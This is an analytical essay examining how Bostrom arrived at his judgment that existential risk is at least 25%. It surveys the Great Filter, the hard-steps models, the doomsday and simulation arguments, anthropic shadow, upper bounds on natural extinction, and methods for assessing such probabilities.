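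A toy example in the paper shows how misleading it can be to use a single best guess for each factor. Suppose that nine factors, each with a best guess of 0.1, determine the chance that a star has a civilization. Their product is one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should hold about 100 civilizations, and the chance of finding it empty is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. Suppose instead that each factor could equally well lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The average for each is still 0.1, but the chance of an empty galaxy rises to 21%, because several factors may be small at once.

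Sandberg and colleagues then did the same with the Drake equation itself. When they drew values at random from published estimates, the chance that we are alone in the galaxy was 30%. When they used their own judgment of the scientific uncertainty, it was 52%, and the chance that we are alone in the observable universe was 38%. In this second calculation, the median number of civilizations in the galaxy was 0.32, but the mean was 27 million because a few combinations of values give enormous numbers.

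These probabilities do not yet account for the absence of visible aliens. Accounting for it puts the chance that we are alone at between 53% and 99.6% for the galaxy, and between 39% and 85% for the observable universe. The low figures come from failed searches for signals from nearby stars, while the high ones assume that the absence of any settlement in our part of the galaxy is good evidence that nobody ever set out to settle it.

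The result depends mostly on how often life begins. They set the median at one origin per habitable planet, which is generous, but with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. This implies roughly a one-in-three chance that life starts on fewer than one habitable planet in 10²². The absence of visible aliens therefore mainly lowers the estimate for how often life begins, and reduces the median estimate of how long civilizations last by at most about half. They concluded that this absence is "only very weak evidence" about whether we will soon go extinct.

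This result gives anyone who had raised an estimate like Bostrom's because of the silence a reason to lower it. Bostrom had hardly done so, and the paper gives a better argument for the verdict he had already reached. The result depends on how much uncertainty one allows about the future. In their model at least one intelligent civilization in a hundred becomes detectable, and they acknowledge that the conclusion could change if that fraction were radically uncertain. It could also change if the uncertainty about the past steps shrank to less than seven orders of magnitude. Finding that life arose independently on Mars would remove much of that uncertainty, so their result doesn't make such a discovery less worrying.

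### Were the past steps really hard?

The case for a filter behind us is stronger if some past steps were very improbable, and in 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter offered a reason to think they were. Humans appeared about 5 billion years into the Sun's expected 10 billion. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than that, Carter argued, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. If it usually needs far longer than a star lasts, it will appear on very few planets and will tend to appear late on those. Carter inferred that our evolution included one or two "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than the time available.

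The fossil record can't show how hard such steps were. Hanson explained this with a burglar who has one hour to pick five locks, which would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. The burglar almost always fails. In the rare successes, the last two locks take the same average time, about 0.24 hours each, even though one is ten times harder. A past step could therefore be improbable enough to account for the whole filter and still look the same in the fossil record as one that was merely difficult.

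Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, proposed that there may have been no hard steps. Humans could have appeared late because Earth took billions of years to become fit for complex cells, then for animals, and finally for us. Steps that seem to have happened only once may have happened several times, with all but one of the lineages dying out. The first species to succeed may also have prevented others from following, as humans perhaps did with the Neanderthals. Mills and colleagues describe their proposal as a testable alternative to Carter's model and say they have not falsified his.

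If Mills and colleagues are right that the past steps weren't hard, an estimate like Bostrom's should go up, provided the absence of visible aliens still needs an explanation. They treat their case against hard steps as a case against the Great Filter too. But Hanson's argument requires only that some step is improbable, and the easier the past steps were, the more likely it is that the improbable one lies ahead. Their better reply is that astronomers have searched so little of the sky that most specialists don't find the lack of signals puzzling. That weakens the inference from missing radio signals more than the inference from missing colonists.

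The geoscientist Andrew Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, defends a revised version of Carter's model that allows for long delays before an innovation changed the planet. For example, about half a billion years passed between the first oxygen-producing photosynthesis and an atmosphere with much oxygen. With delays totalling 1.5 billion years, the best fit falls from four hard steps to two or three, including the emergence of humans. His candidates for the others are oxygen-producing photosynthesis and the origin of complex cells. He sees no compelling evidence that the origin of life was improbable.

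On Watson's view, Martian microbes would be only mildly bad news, as in the variation above that gave the origin of life 5%. Oxygen on planets around other stars would be much worse. His model predicts that astronomers will almost certainly not find an atmosphere that life has made rich in oxygen, whereas the alternative without hard steps predicts that long-lived planets with life will usually develop one. Because nonliving processes can also make oxygen, he recommends looking for methane alongside it. Convincingly detecting both would count against a filter at photosynthesis and raise the probability of one ahead of us.

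### The Martian mudstone

New evidence has come from Mars since Bostrom wrote. In September 2025, NASA announced that a sample drilled by its Perseverance rover from a rock called Cheyava Falls contained a potential biosignature, a feature that living things might have produced but that does not confirm life. The rock lies in a dried-up river valley. According to Space Daily's *In September 2025, NASA announced that a Perseverance sample* (2026), it preserves organic carbon and traces of chemical reactions that could have supplied microbes with energy.

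Further results in June 2026 showed that the rover had detected organic material hundreds of times in two mudstones, the most robust such finding yet in Jezero crater (Gohd 2026, *Did NASA just find evidence of ancient life on Mars?*). The material includes macromolecular carbon, which is made of large, complex molecules (Thompson 2026, *NASA Mars rover finds record-breaking trove of organic molecules*). Organic molecules can form without life, however, and Inyama (2026) wrote in *A Mars rover found organic carbon just sitting on a rock* that only samples returned to Earth can settle where these came from. In 1996 scientists reported possible traces of microbes in a Martian meteorite, which Hanson discussed as evidence that life might start easily, but most researchers now think that nonliving chemistry produced the traces.

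For now, the mudstone should raise an estimate like Bostrom's only slightly. In the invented example, the chance of finding independent life on Mars was 30% before any search. If the mudstone raised that to 40%, the probability of a filter ahead would go from 20% to about 22%, and the total chance of disaster from 28% to about 30%. Even that increase may be too large, since any Martian microbes might be related to life on Earth.

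## The doomsday argument, our survival record and the simulation argument

Besides the Great Filter argument, which starts from the lack of visible signs of alien life, Bostrom considered indirect arguments based on our own position as observers: how early in human history we live, how long our ancestors survived, and whether our world might be a computer simulation. He declined to apply the doomsday argument to humanity, but he took the simulation argument seriously and called its conclusion pessimistic.

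### From a birth rank to a forecast

Brandon Carter, the physicist who proposed the "hard steps" in evolution, first thought of the doomsday argument but did not publish it. John Leslie published it in 1989. In *Anthropic Bias*, a book about observation selection effects, Bostrom (2002) explains the argument by comparing two guesses about how many humans will ever live, 200 billion and 200 trillion.

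Suppose that what you know about wars, asteroids and other dangers leads you to give the smaller total a probability of 5% and the larger total 95%. About 60 billion people came before you, so your birth rank is roughly 60 billion. Now reason as if you were a random draw from all the humans who will ever live. The chance of drawing your particular rank is one in 200 billion if the smaller total is right, and one in 200 trillion if the larger one is. Your rank is therefore 1,000 times more probable on the smaller total, and Bayes' rule gives that total a new probability of

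(0.05 × 1,000) / (0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95 × 1) = 50 / 50.95 = 98%

The same arithmetic is uncontroversial when applied to balls in urns. One urn contains ten numbered balls and another contains a million. You choose an urn by tossing a coin, draw a ball at random, and get number 7. You should be 99.999% sure that you chose the urn with ten balls.

The dispute is about whether living at a particular time is enough like drawing a ball at random from an urn. Bostrom agrees that no random process assigned humans to the centuries they live in. He treats the randomness only as a rule for assigning probabilities, which he calls the Self-Sampling Assumption. Under this rule, you reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, the group you should compare yourself with.

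The astrophysicist Richard Gott published a cruder version of the argument in 1993. He assumed only that we live at a random point in the sequence of human births. His method gives 95% confidence that between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion people are still to come. Bostrom rejected it because it ignores everything else we know. For example, a terrorist who is ready to blow up Stonehenge tonight should not use its age to predict how long it will last. Leslie avoided this mistake by starting from a probability based on all the other evidence and then adjusting it. Someone who was almost certain of a long human future before the adjustment could still be fairly confident of one afterwards.

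Even a valid doomsday argument would be evidence about the total number of human births, which is different from the probability of existential disaster. The total could be small because humans go extinct, because the population shrinks and then survives for a very long time, or because humans become posthumans who belong to a different reference class. Bostrom would not have counted a successful transition to posthumanity as a disaster.

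### Who belongs in the reference class

In his 2002 article, Bostrom wrote that the doomsday argument might be theoretically sound, but that some of the conditions for applying it do not hold, so using it on our actual case "would be a mistake". His reasons mainly concern the reference class, and he gave them in other work, most fully in the book.

A badly chosen class leads to absurd forecasts. If you compared yourself only with people born on your own birthday or after 2002, then a few months into 2003 you would already be suspiciously early in that group, and you would have to conclude that humanity was about to die out. Leslie thought people could choose the class more or less freely, provided they adjusted their starting probabilities to match. Bostrom replied that the starting probability is supposed to come from the evidence about wars, diseases and so on, which doesn't change with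 the choice of class.

His example is the class of people who know that Francis Crick and James Watson discovered the structure of DNA. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 billion people have been born so far, that either 20 billion or 200 billion are still to be born, and that you give the shorter future a 20% probability. If your class is all humans, its total is either 80 billion or 260 billion, and the doomsday calculation raises the probability of the shorter future to 45%. Now suppose that 2 billion people so far have known about Crick and Watson, and that half of everyone born from now on will. The total for this class is either 12 billion or 102 billion, and the same calculation raises the probability to 68%. You belong to both classes, so you need a reason to prefer one answer to the other.

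Including everyone in the reference class also causes problems. Imagine that Adam and Eve know they will have billions of descendants if Eve becomes pregnant, and none if she doesn't. If all those descendants belong in the class, a pregnancy would make Adam and Eve incredibly early members of it. They should therefore be almost certain that Eve will not become pregnant, however hard they try to conceive. Leslie was willing to accept conclusions like this, but Bostrom found them deeply counterintuitive and looked for a way to avoid them.

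His solution was to apply the sampling rule to "observer-moments", short stretches of an observer's life, and to let different moments have different reference classes. He tested it on a simple imaginary case in which a machine tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the machine creates one person, who has a black beard. If it lands heads, the machine creates two people in separate rooms, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. Everyone knows the setup but spends the first hour in the dark, unable to see their own beard. Suppose you are one of them, and when the lights come on you see that your beard is black. How likely is it that the coin landed tails?

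Doomsday-style reasoning gives tails a probability of two-thirds. While you were in the dark, your chance of having a black beard was 100% if the coin had landed tails but only 50% if it had landed heads, so seeing that you have one is evidence for tails. The black-bearded person is like someone alive today, who exists whether human history is short or long, while the white-bearded person is like the people of the far future, who exist only if it is long.

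Bostrom pointed out that you have lost information as well as gained it. In the dark you knew "I am now someone who can't see my beard", and that is no longer true. If your reference class now contains only moments at which people know that their beards are black, you were bound to find yourself in such a moment whichever way the coin fell. The discovery is then no evidence about the coin, and the probability of tails stays at one-half. In the same way, if people in the distant future are not in our reference class, our early birth rank is no evidence against their existence.

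However, the class must include some observers whose observations differ from ours, because otherwise we couldn't test theories of the universe. If the universe is large enough, some observers will get almost any given measurement by chance or delusion. Every theory would then predict that somebody makes the measurement we made. If we compared ourselves only with those people, we would have no reason to prefer a theory on which the measurement is normal to one on which it is a freak result.

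Bostrom found no single correct reference class between these limits, and he suspected that the choice would always be partly subjective. He proposed judging each application by how much it depends on that choice. The cosmological reasoning works with almost any sensible class. The doomsday argument needs a very inclusive class that covers people in the distant future, who may have different beliefs and concerns, and perhaps minds that run on different hardware. The argument has more force against a future with enormous numbers of people very similar to us.

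Bostrom's book therefore supports a weaker verdict than the article does. It shows that a reasonable person can reject the doomsday argument, but not that everyone must. Anyone who accepts the odd advice to Adam and Eve can keep both the inclusive reference class and the gloomy forecast. Bostrom also gives no independent rule for excluding our distant descendants from that class, so a believer in the doomsday argument can fairly suspect him of excluding them because he disliked the result.

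### Does existing count as evidence?

A rival reply keeps everyone in the reference class but also counts your existence as evidence. If more people will ever live, there are more chances for you to be one of them, so your existence favours larger totals. Bostrom calls this the Self-Indication Assumption. It favours 200 trillion people over 200 billion by a factor of 1,000, which changes the original odds of 1 to 19 into 1 to 19,000. Your birth rank then favours the smaller total by the same factor, which returns the odds to 1 to 19, a 5% probability of the smaller total.

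The two effects cancel exactly, whatever the numbers, but Bostrom rejected this reply because of what the assumption implies in other cases. He imagined physicists in 2100 with two remaining theories, one on which the universe contains a trillion trillion observers and one on which it contains a trillion times more. When they are about to run a simple experiment to decide between the theories, a "presumptuous philosopher" tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already about a trillion times more likely to be true. Bostrom thought that nobody should believe the philosopher or, therefore, accept the assumption.

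Later defenders of the doomsday argument also rejected this reply. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) argues that the cancellation fails once one considers the different ways observers could be spread through space, and concludes that the annual risk of global catastrophe exceeds 0.2%. An annual risk of exactly 0.2% compounds to about 18% over a century. The paper allows for a more hopeful outcome in which the birth rate falls and the species lasts much longer.

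Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013), in *Universal Doomsday*, considered a universe with many civilizations. Long-lived civilizations would contain far more observers than short-lived ones, so if they were common, we should expect to find ourselves in one. We seem to live in a young civilization, which suggests that long-lived ones are rare. They found that this argument has some force, but that its conclusion is less pessimistic than that of the traditional doomsday argument, at least when a civilization faces only a few early threats.

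None of this can be the source of Bostrom's 25%. In the same article, he rejected the application of the doomsday argument, and someone who accepted it would probably have chosen a very different number. In the example with two totals, someone who began with a 25% probability for the smaller total would end with 99.7%. Leslie accepted the argument but still gave only a 30% risk of extinction over five centuries, partly because he thought the argument much weaker if the future is not yet determined.

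### Why long survival proves less than it seems

Bostrom drew a more modest lesson from observation selection effects. He argued that our species' long record of surviving natural hazards is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because only survivors can look back on their past.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, calculated how much survivors can underestimate a risk when they rely on their own planet's record. Suppose 1,000 planets have early humans, and each planet has a 50% chance over a million years of a giant volcanic eruption that humans survive only 10% of the time. About 500 planets have no eruption, and humans survive on about 50 of the other 500. Of the 550 planets with surviving humans, only 50, or 9.1%, show traces of an eruption. The true chance was 50%, so anyone who estimated it from the average survivor's record would be too low by a factor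 of 5.5.

The deadlier the event, the worse the error becomes. If nobody could survive the eruption, nobody anywhere would find traces of one in their own past, and the record would contain no information about how often it happens. Ćirković and colleagues called this missing part of the record an "anthropic shadow". It affects estimates based mainly on evidence found on Earth, such as craters and volcanic ash. Astronomers can correct for it by counting asteroids through telescopes, because an asteroid that has not yet hit us has not killed anyone who might count it. An equivalent check for supervolcanoes is harder to find.

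Critics reply that survival is ordinary evidence. Suppose you think our planet is equally likely to be safe or to be a dangerous kind on which 80% of species like ours die out. If you count your own existence as evidence, the probability that it is dangerous should fall from 50% to 17%, because you were less likely to survive on a dangerous planet. If you only compare yourself with other survivors, the probability stays at 50%. The first method uses the same idea as the Self-Indication Assumption, which Bostrom had rejected. People who disagree about the presumptuous philosopher will therefore tend to disagree about the anthropic shadow.

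### Limits on natural extinction

One way around the problem is to use a fact that would look different if the universe were dangerous. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) used the date of Earth's formation, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They were especially concerned about vacuum decay, the expanding bubble of destruction that Bostrom had listed under physics disasters. The bubble would expand at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming or observe the places it had already destroyed.

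If such events are frequent, few regions of space last long enough for observers to appear on a planet that formed late. If the average time between disasters is τ, a region survives for a time t with probability e^(−t/τ). Tegmark and Bostrom multiplied this by an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each date. They found that observers would have less than a 5% chance of living on a planet that formed as late as ours if τ were under 2.5 billion years, and less than a 0.1% chance if it were under 1.1 billion. They concluded with 99.9% confidence that natural events permanently sterilise a planet like ours less than about once in a billion years.

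The calculation assumes that a disaster can ruin a region before its planets have formed. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* objects that this is wrong for most of the dangers Tegmark and Bostrom considered. Hostile robots spreading through space, for example, would more plausibly seize existing planets than wait for new ones. The criticism matters less for vacuum decay, which would prevent any later planets from forming. Tegmark and Bostrom also had separate evidence about several other dangers. For example, none of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole in the past 4.6 billion years, and if a distant one had, people on Earth could have survived to observe it.

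Their limit applies only to disasters that sterilise the planet, but a disaster could kill every human without doing that. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall addressed human extinction directly in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), using the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual chance of natural extinction were one in 14,000, a species would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting that long. If it were one in 87,000, the species would have a 10% chance. They concluded that the annual chance is almost certainly below one in 14,000 and probably below one in 87,000. Using the roughly two million years for which the genus *Homo* has survived gives a limit ten times lower.

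| Limit | What it covers | Annual chance below | Chance per century below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark and Bostrom | Permanent sterilisation of the planet by natural events | 1 in 1 billion | 0.00001% |
| Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, almost certain | Natural human extinction | 1 in 14,000 | 0.7% |
| Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, probable | Natural human extinction | 1 in 87,000 | 0.1% |
| Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, from the genus *Homo* | Natural human extinction | 1 in 870,000 | 0.01% |

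Snyder-Beattie and colleagues judged that survivorship bias was unlikely to change their limits much. Bostrom had asked in 2002 whether frequent natural disasters would lead us to expect to be "more primitive humans than we are". If species usually died young, most observers should belong to young species, and a 200,000-year record would still be surprising. The main exception would be if observers like us could hardly ever appear sooner. Bostrom left the question open because he thought answering it required a solution to the reference-class problem. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions* later gave a firmer answer, citing the long survival record as evidence that natural risk is small over a couple of centuries and adding that studies of specific natural hazards support the same conclusion.

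These limits make it hard to get to 25% from natural hazards in the near future. But Bostrom's figure has no time limit, and small annual risks add up. A constant risk of one in 870,000 a year would reach 25% after about 250,000 years. Natural hazards could therefore matter to a species that stayed on one planet with today's technology for that long, although Bostrom would already have counted such permanent stagnation as a crunch.

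Humanity's long record of surviving volcanoes provides no evidence about weapons that nobody has built yet. Even for nuclear weapons, the record is too short to rule out a substantial risk: if they had carried a 1% risk of existential disaster every year since 1945, humanity would still have had about a 44% chance of reaching 2026 without one. Bostrom believed that the greatest dangers come from technology because he had studied those dangers directly, and the survival record neither proves nor refutes his belief.

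### The simulation argument

Bostrom had drafted his simulation argument by May 2001, the date on the working paper, *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* (2001). In the published version, *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003), he first assumes that a computer would be conscious if it reproduced the workings of a human brain in enough detail. He then considers how many minds an advanced civilization could create this way.

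Bostrom estimated that an ancestor-simulation, his term for a recreation of the mental lives of everyone in human history, would take between 10³³ and 10³⁶ computer operations. A computer with the mass of a large planet could perform about 10⁴² operations per second, so it could do this with at most about a millionth of its power for one second. The simulation could fill in microscopic details only when somebody looked at them.

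He then calculated the fraction of people with experiences like ours who live in simulations:

f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N_I) / (f_P × f_I × N_I + 1)

Here f_P is the fraction of civilizations at our level that become posthuman, f_I is the fraction of those interested in running ancestor-simulations, and N_I is the average number an interested civilization runs. Multiplying the three gives the average number of simulated histories for each original one, and the 1 in the formula stands for the original. The formula treats simulated and original histories as containing the same number of people on average.

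Suppose that only 10% of civilizations become posthuman and only 1% of those are interested, but that each interested civilization runs a million simulations. There are then 1,000 simulated histories for each original, and 99.9% of people like us live in simulations. Because N_I could be far larger than a million, the fraction will be close to one unless f_P or f_I is extremely small. At least one of three statements must therefore be true:

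1. Almost no civilizations at our level become posthuman.
2. Almost no posthuman civilizations run ancestor-simulations.
3. Almost all people with experiences like ours live in simulations.

Bostrom argues that if the last statement is true, we should believe we are almost certainly simulated. He compares our situation to not knowing whether you carry a DNA sequence that has no noticeable effects. If you know that 80% of people carry it and you have never been tested for it, you should be 80% confident that you carry it too.

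### Can he reject one argument and keep the other?

One objection is that the simulation argument resembles the doomsday argument. Both treat you as a typical member of a larger group, and Bostrom had just refused to draw conclusions about the human future that way. If we can't trust this reasoning to predict extinction, why trust it to show that we live in a computer?

Bostrom answers that the simulation argument rests on a much weaker premise. The doomsday argument requires you to treat yourself as a random sample from all humans, past and future, even though you know which century you live in. The simulation argument assumes you are typical only with respect to something you don't know, which is whether you are simulated. You can't tell this from your own experience, just as you can't tell whether you carry a particular DNA sequence without a test. He adds that if everyone bet that they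 belonged to the larger group, almost everyone would win.

The reply is persuasive when the simulated minds have exactly the same experiences as yours, because you then cannot tell which of them you are. But simulated people would usually have different experiences from yours, and for them Bostrom relies on the comparison with DNA. That comparison works only if nothing about your experiences makes it more or less likely that you are simulated. Someone who thinks future civilizations would simulate only famous people or dramatic events, for instance, might treat their own ordinary life as evidence that they are not simulated.

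### What the simulation argument does to the odds

Most people don't believe that they live in a simulation. Bostrom argued in 2002 that they must then accept either that we are almost certain never to become posthuman or that almost no posthuman civilization contains anyone who runs many ancestor-simulations. He called this conclusion "a pessimistic one" because it rules out many good futures.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that before hearing the argument someone gives 20% to humanity never becoming posthuman, 20% to a posthuman future with hardly any simulations, and 60% to a posthuman future with huge numbers of them, all while assuming that we live in the original history. The argument rules out the 60% case. Its probability has to go somewhere else:

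| Where the 60% goes | We never become posthuman | Posthumans run few or no simulations | We live in a simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to never becoming posthuman | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| All to few or no simulations | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Evenly between those two | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| All to living in a simulation | 20% | 20% | 60% |

Anyone who rejects the idea that we live in a simulation must divide the 60% between the other two columns. Unless all of it goes to a future without simulations, the probability that humanity never becomes posthuman rises. Bostrom defines that outcome as an existential disaster, so the simulation argument gives a clearer reason for a high estimate than his other indirect arguments do.

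The simulation argument doesn't produce a probability of existential disaster, because its formula rules out some combinations of beliefs but doesn't determine how to divide the probability among the rest. In the 2003 paper, Bostrom suggested dividing it "roughly evenly" among the three statements, because we know so little about which is true. That would give a probability of about a third to the statement that almost no civilizations become posthuman, which is more than 25%. But he published this suggestion after the 25% judgment and did not say that he had used it to set the earlier figure.

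The other two statements are not entirely reassuring either. If we live in a simulation, its operators might switch it off when we were about to become posthuman, because simulating a posthuman civilization could take too much computing power. If nobody runs ancestor-simulations, perhaps almost every advanced civilization enforces a ban on them, or perhaps posthumans lose the wish to run them, because they consider the simulations cruel or have more efficient ways to enjoy themselves. Such a society could be excellent by its own standards and perhaps by ours. But Bostrom inferred that it would contain hardly any wealthy, independent people with human-like desires who were free to act on them, and someone who thinks a good future needs such people might count it as a shriek.

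New evidence could change how we divide the probability. For example, Bostrom argues that if humans one day ran ancestor-simulations themselves, that would be strong evidence that civilizations become posthuman and choose to run such simulations. We would then have to conclude that we almost certainly live in a simulation.

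## How the figure of 25% rests on personal judgment

Bostrom reached the figure of 25% by weighing all the evidence together, without a calculation. He stated it after presenting the simulation argument and spending a few paragraphs on the psychology of risk. A reader can see what evidence he had in mind, but not how he got from it to 25% instead of 10% or 40%.

### Biases in judging risk

If people misjudge danger in a predictable direction, an estimate that relies on intuition needs correcting. Bostrom himself proposed one such error, which he called good-story bias. Most people encounter the distant future mainly in films, television and novels, so the disasters that feel realistic to them may be the ones that make good plots. A sudden extinction with no warning and no successors would make a duller film than an invasion of monsters that human heroes fight off, so it may seem more far-fetched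 even if it is much more probable. In a footnote, he gave an extremely small probability to a conventional war between humans and robots of roughly human ability, a favourite scenario in the media.

Correcting for good-story bias means lowering the probability one gives to exciting disasters and raising the probability one gives to boring ones. Bostrom thought this might also raise the total, but that depends on the initial estimates. Suppose the correction halves the probability of exciting disasters and doubles that of boring ones. Someone who began with 2% for exciting disasters and 8% for boring ones would go from a total of 10% to 17%. If those two starting figures were swapped, the total would fall from 10% to 8%.

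Published research was less useful to him. About three quarters of drivers think they are safer than the typical driver, and they could be right if "typical" means average. If three drivers have no accidents and a fourth has four, three quarters of them are safer than average. Bostrom noted this problem and said that some of the studies avoid it. The problem also doesn't arise in a survey of sociologists, almost half of whom expected to become one of the top ten in their field, since only ten of them could be right.

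Most people also think that common dangers are less likely to affect them than other people. All this suggests that people are too optimistic, but other findings suggest the opposite. Many researchers believed that the public overestimates well-publicised dangers such as plane crashes and murders, and one study found that people overestimate a wide range of everyday threats to their own health. Another concluded that the data are consistent with the public judging risk rationally, apart from a slight error because exact information takes effort to remember. Bostrom wondered whether a bias might disappear once researchers agree that it exists, as a known pattern in share prices does.

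Bostrom called the evidence on bias in judging risk ambiguous. He also warned that even firm evidence of bias about personal risks would not carry over easily to existential ones. Drivers who think accidents happen to other people are comparing themselves with those people, but extinction would happen to everyone, so there would be no one to compare oneself with.

Bostrom did not discuss how writing a long list of possible existential disasters might have biased his own estimate. People tend to judge an event more probable when examples come to mind easily, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Bostrom probably had more examples in mind than most people, and this could have raised his figure, even if good-story bias could have lowered other people's.

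### From the evidence to the number

Bostrom moves from the evidence to the figure in four sentences. He first says that the indirect arguments together add important constraints to what one can learn by studying particular technologies, but that he has no room for the details. He then says that on the balance of evidence "it would appear unreasonable not to assign a substantial probability" to an existential disaster. Third, he gives his opinion that a figure below 25% would be misguided. Finally, he says that the subject would deserve very serious attention even if the probability were about 1%.

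He gives no weights, no range and no calculation. His verdicts on the separate arguments do offer some clues. He thought that the Great Filter told us little, and he refused to apply the doomsday argument to our case. As he read it, humanity's long survival is a poor reason for confidence, but that doesn't make it a reason for alarm. The psychology was ambiguous. What remains is his list of hazards and the simulation argument, whose conclusion he did call pessimistic. If Bostrom followed his own verdicts, most of the 25% came from his view of particular technologies, perhaps with something added for the simulation argument. He never says so, however, and his list of hazards, which has no numbers, gives readers no way to work out the proportions. (In a 2006 talk he said that numbers of this sort were "grabbed from a hat".)

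### What would make a lower number misguided?

Bostrom could report a "subjective opinion" without having to persuade anyone, but because he called lower numbers "misguided", he needed to give reasons that other people ought to accept.

Bostrom labels only the 25% threshold as opinion, not the claim in the preceding sentence that the probability is substantial. He seems to have thought that the evidence established a substantial probability and that the 25% line was his own judgment. In his later section on ethics, he strengthens the claim, writing that the earlier sections have argued for a "very substantial" combined probability.

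The criticism would be justified if the evidence were strong enough to raise every reasonable starting belief to at least 25%. Suppose two people agree that the evidence is three times as probable if humanity is heading for disaster as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, someone who started at 50% should end at 75%, and someone who started at 5% should end at about 14%. Both have used the evidence correctly. Calling the second person misguided would require showing either that 5% was an unreasonable starting point or that the evidence is more than six times as probable if disaster is coming.

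In most sciences, new evidence keeps arriving, so the starting belief soon stops mattering. In their review *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (2024, first published in 2020), Beard, Rowe and Fox point out that evidence about existential risk is too sparse for this to happen. Two careful people can therefore hold very different estimates of the risk for a long time.

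One could also use the direct method to justify a minimum, by arguing for the lowest defensible probability of each hazard and then combining these probabilities. For example, if nobody could reasonably put any of four independent hazards below 7%, nobody could reasonably put the total below 1 − 0.93⁴, or about 25%. But one would have to defend each 7%, and Bostrom does not defend a minimum for any hazard.

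Bostrom identifies several bad reasons for a low estimate. People may put too much trust in humanity's record of survival, dismiss a disaster because it sounds dull, or overlook dangers that nobody has thought of yet. Anyone whose low estimate depends on one of these mistakes should raise it, but Bostrom doesn't show by how much. He also has no answer to someone who makes none of these mistakes but thinks that self-copying robots will never work outdoors, or that governments will handle engineered viruses well enough.

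Bostrom also concedes, in the section on ethics, that responsible thinkers could make "a fairly broad range of differing estimates". This is consistent with his minimum of 25% if all the responsible estimates are above it, but he doesn't explain why a lower estimate would be irresponsible. He makes a good case against people who are nearly certain that everything will turn out well, but offers little beyond his own disagreement against someone who says 15%.

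### Why betting odds cannot settle it

Bostrom points out in a footnote that nobody could collect a bet on extinction. A market price would therefore not reveal how likely people think extinction is. Someone who put the chance of an event at 25% would normally pay up to $25 for a ticket that pays $100 if it happens. But a ticket that pays $100 if humans are extinct by 2100 is worthless even to a buyer who is certain of extinction. Its price would stay near zero whatever people believed, so a low price would not be evidence against Bostrom's estimate.

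The forecasting site Metaculus had the same difficulty. According to Beard and colleagues, it asked users to forecast human extinction "in good faith" because it could not reward them for being right. Beard and colleagues mention two ways around the problem. Traders could buy and sell something useful in a catastrophe, such as places in a survival shelter, or they could bet on near misses, such as a large asteroid passing closer than the Moon.

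A sceptic could also pay first, giving a believer $75 today in return for $100 if people are still around on an agreed date. Ignoring interest, the believer breaks even if the chance of extinction by then is 25%. In practice interest is hard to ignore, because someone who merely needs a loan would accept the same terms. The bet also needs a date, which Bostrom doesn't give, and it covers only extinction. People would survive a crunch and could collect on a bet about it, but they could never be sure that humanity's stagnation was permanent.

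### How reviewers rate this kind of judgment

Beard and colleagues surveyed published estimates of the probability of existential hazards. They found that 45% of their sources relied at least partly on subjective opinion, without direct reference to models, data or analytical arguments. These included every source on the danger from AI. Bostrom's method was therefore common, as one would expect for events without precedent.

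Beard and colleagues describe the judgments of the astronomer Martin Rees and the economist Nicholas Stern as opinions given without clear reasoning. They call Bostrom's similar, but add that he appears to have taken a starting belief from analytical arguments (the doomsday, simulation and Great Filter arguments) and then updated it on "the balance of evidence". This description makes his procedure sound more orderly than it was. He states no starting belief, and he presents such arguments as adding constraints to the study of particular technologies, not as his starting point.

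At best, Beard and colleagues say, such estimates are what the researchers Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel called "holistic probability assessments" in 2013. The assessor thinks carefully about everything relevant and then names a probability for the whole. Tonn and Stiefel also described methods that expose more of the reasoning:

- In the "whole evidence Bayesian" approach, the assessor divides the risk into mutually exclusive threats and estimates both how probable each one is and how likely it would be to end in disaster.
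- In "evidential reasoning", the assessor says how far each piece of evidence supports survival and how far it supports extinction, and may leave the rest open. Human adaptability might contribute 30% towards surviving the next thousand years and 10% towards not surviving, with 60% uncommitted. A formula then combines the contributions.
- In the scenario method, the assessor imagines one path to extinction after another and estimates what share of all possible futures they make up.

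Bostrom came close to the whole evidence approach. He listed the threats and roughly ranked them, but did not give a probability for each. If he had, a critic could have disputed his figure for nanotechnology, for example, and calculated how changing it affected the total. Beard and colleagues found that nobody in the field had yet used any of these three methods well, although the methods involve little more than writing down one's assumptions.

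Rowe and Beard (2018) had also rated individual opinion as a method in an earlier working paper, *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*. The two sets of ratings agree on the method's main weakness and main attraction, but on little else.

| Individual opinion | Rating in 2018 | Rating in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Rigour | Low | Low to medium |
| Handling of uncertainty | High | Very low |
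| Simplicity or accessibility | High | High |
| Ease of communication or usefulness | High | Low |

The rating on uncertainty probably reversed because the question changed. The 2018 rating favored methods that can produce a useful answer when people know very little, and a person can always offer an opinion. The later review put more emphasis on whether a method measures its own uncertainty and counteracts bias. Bostrom's sentence does poorly by that standard, though a single exact figure would do worse, since his sentence leaves everything above 25% open. Both sets of ratings are themselves informal judgments.

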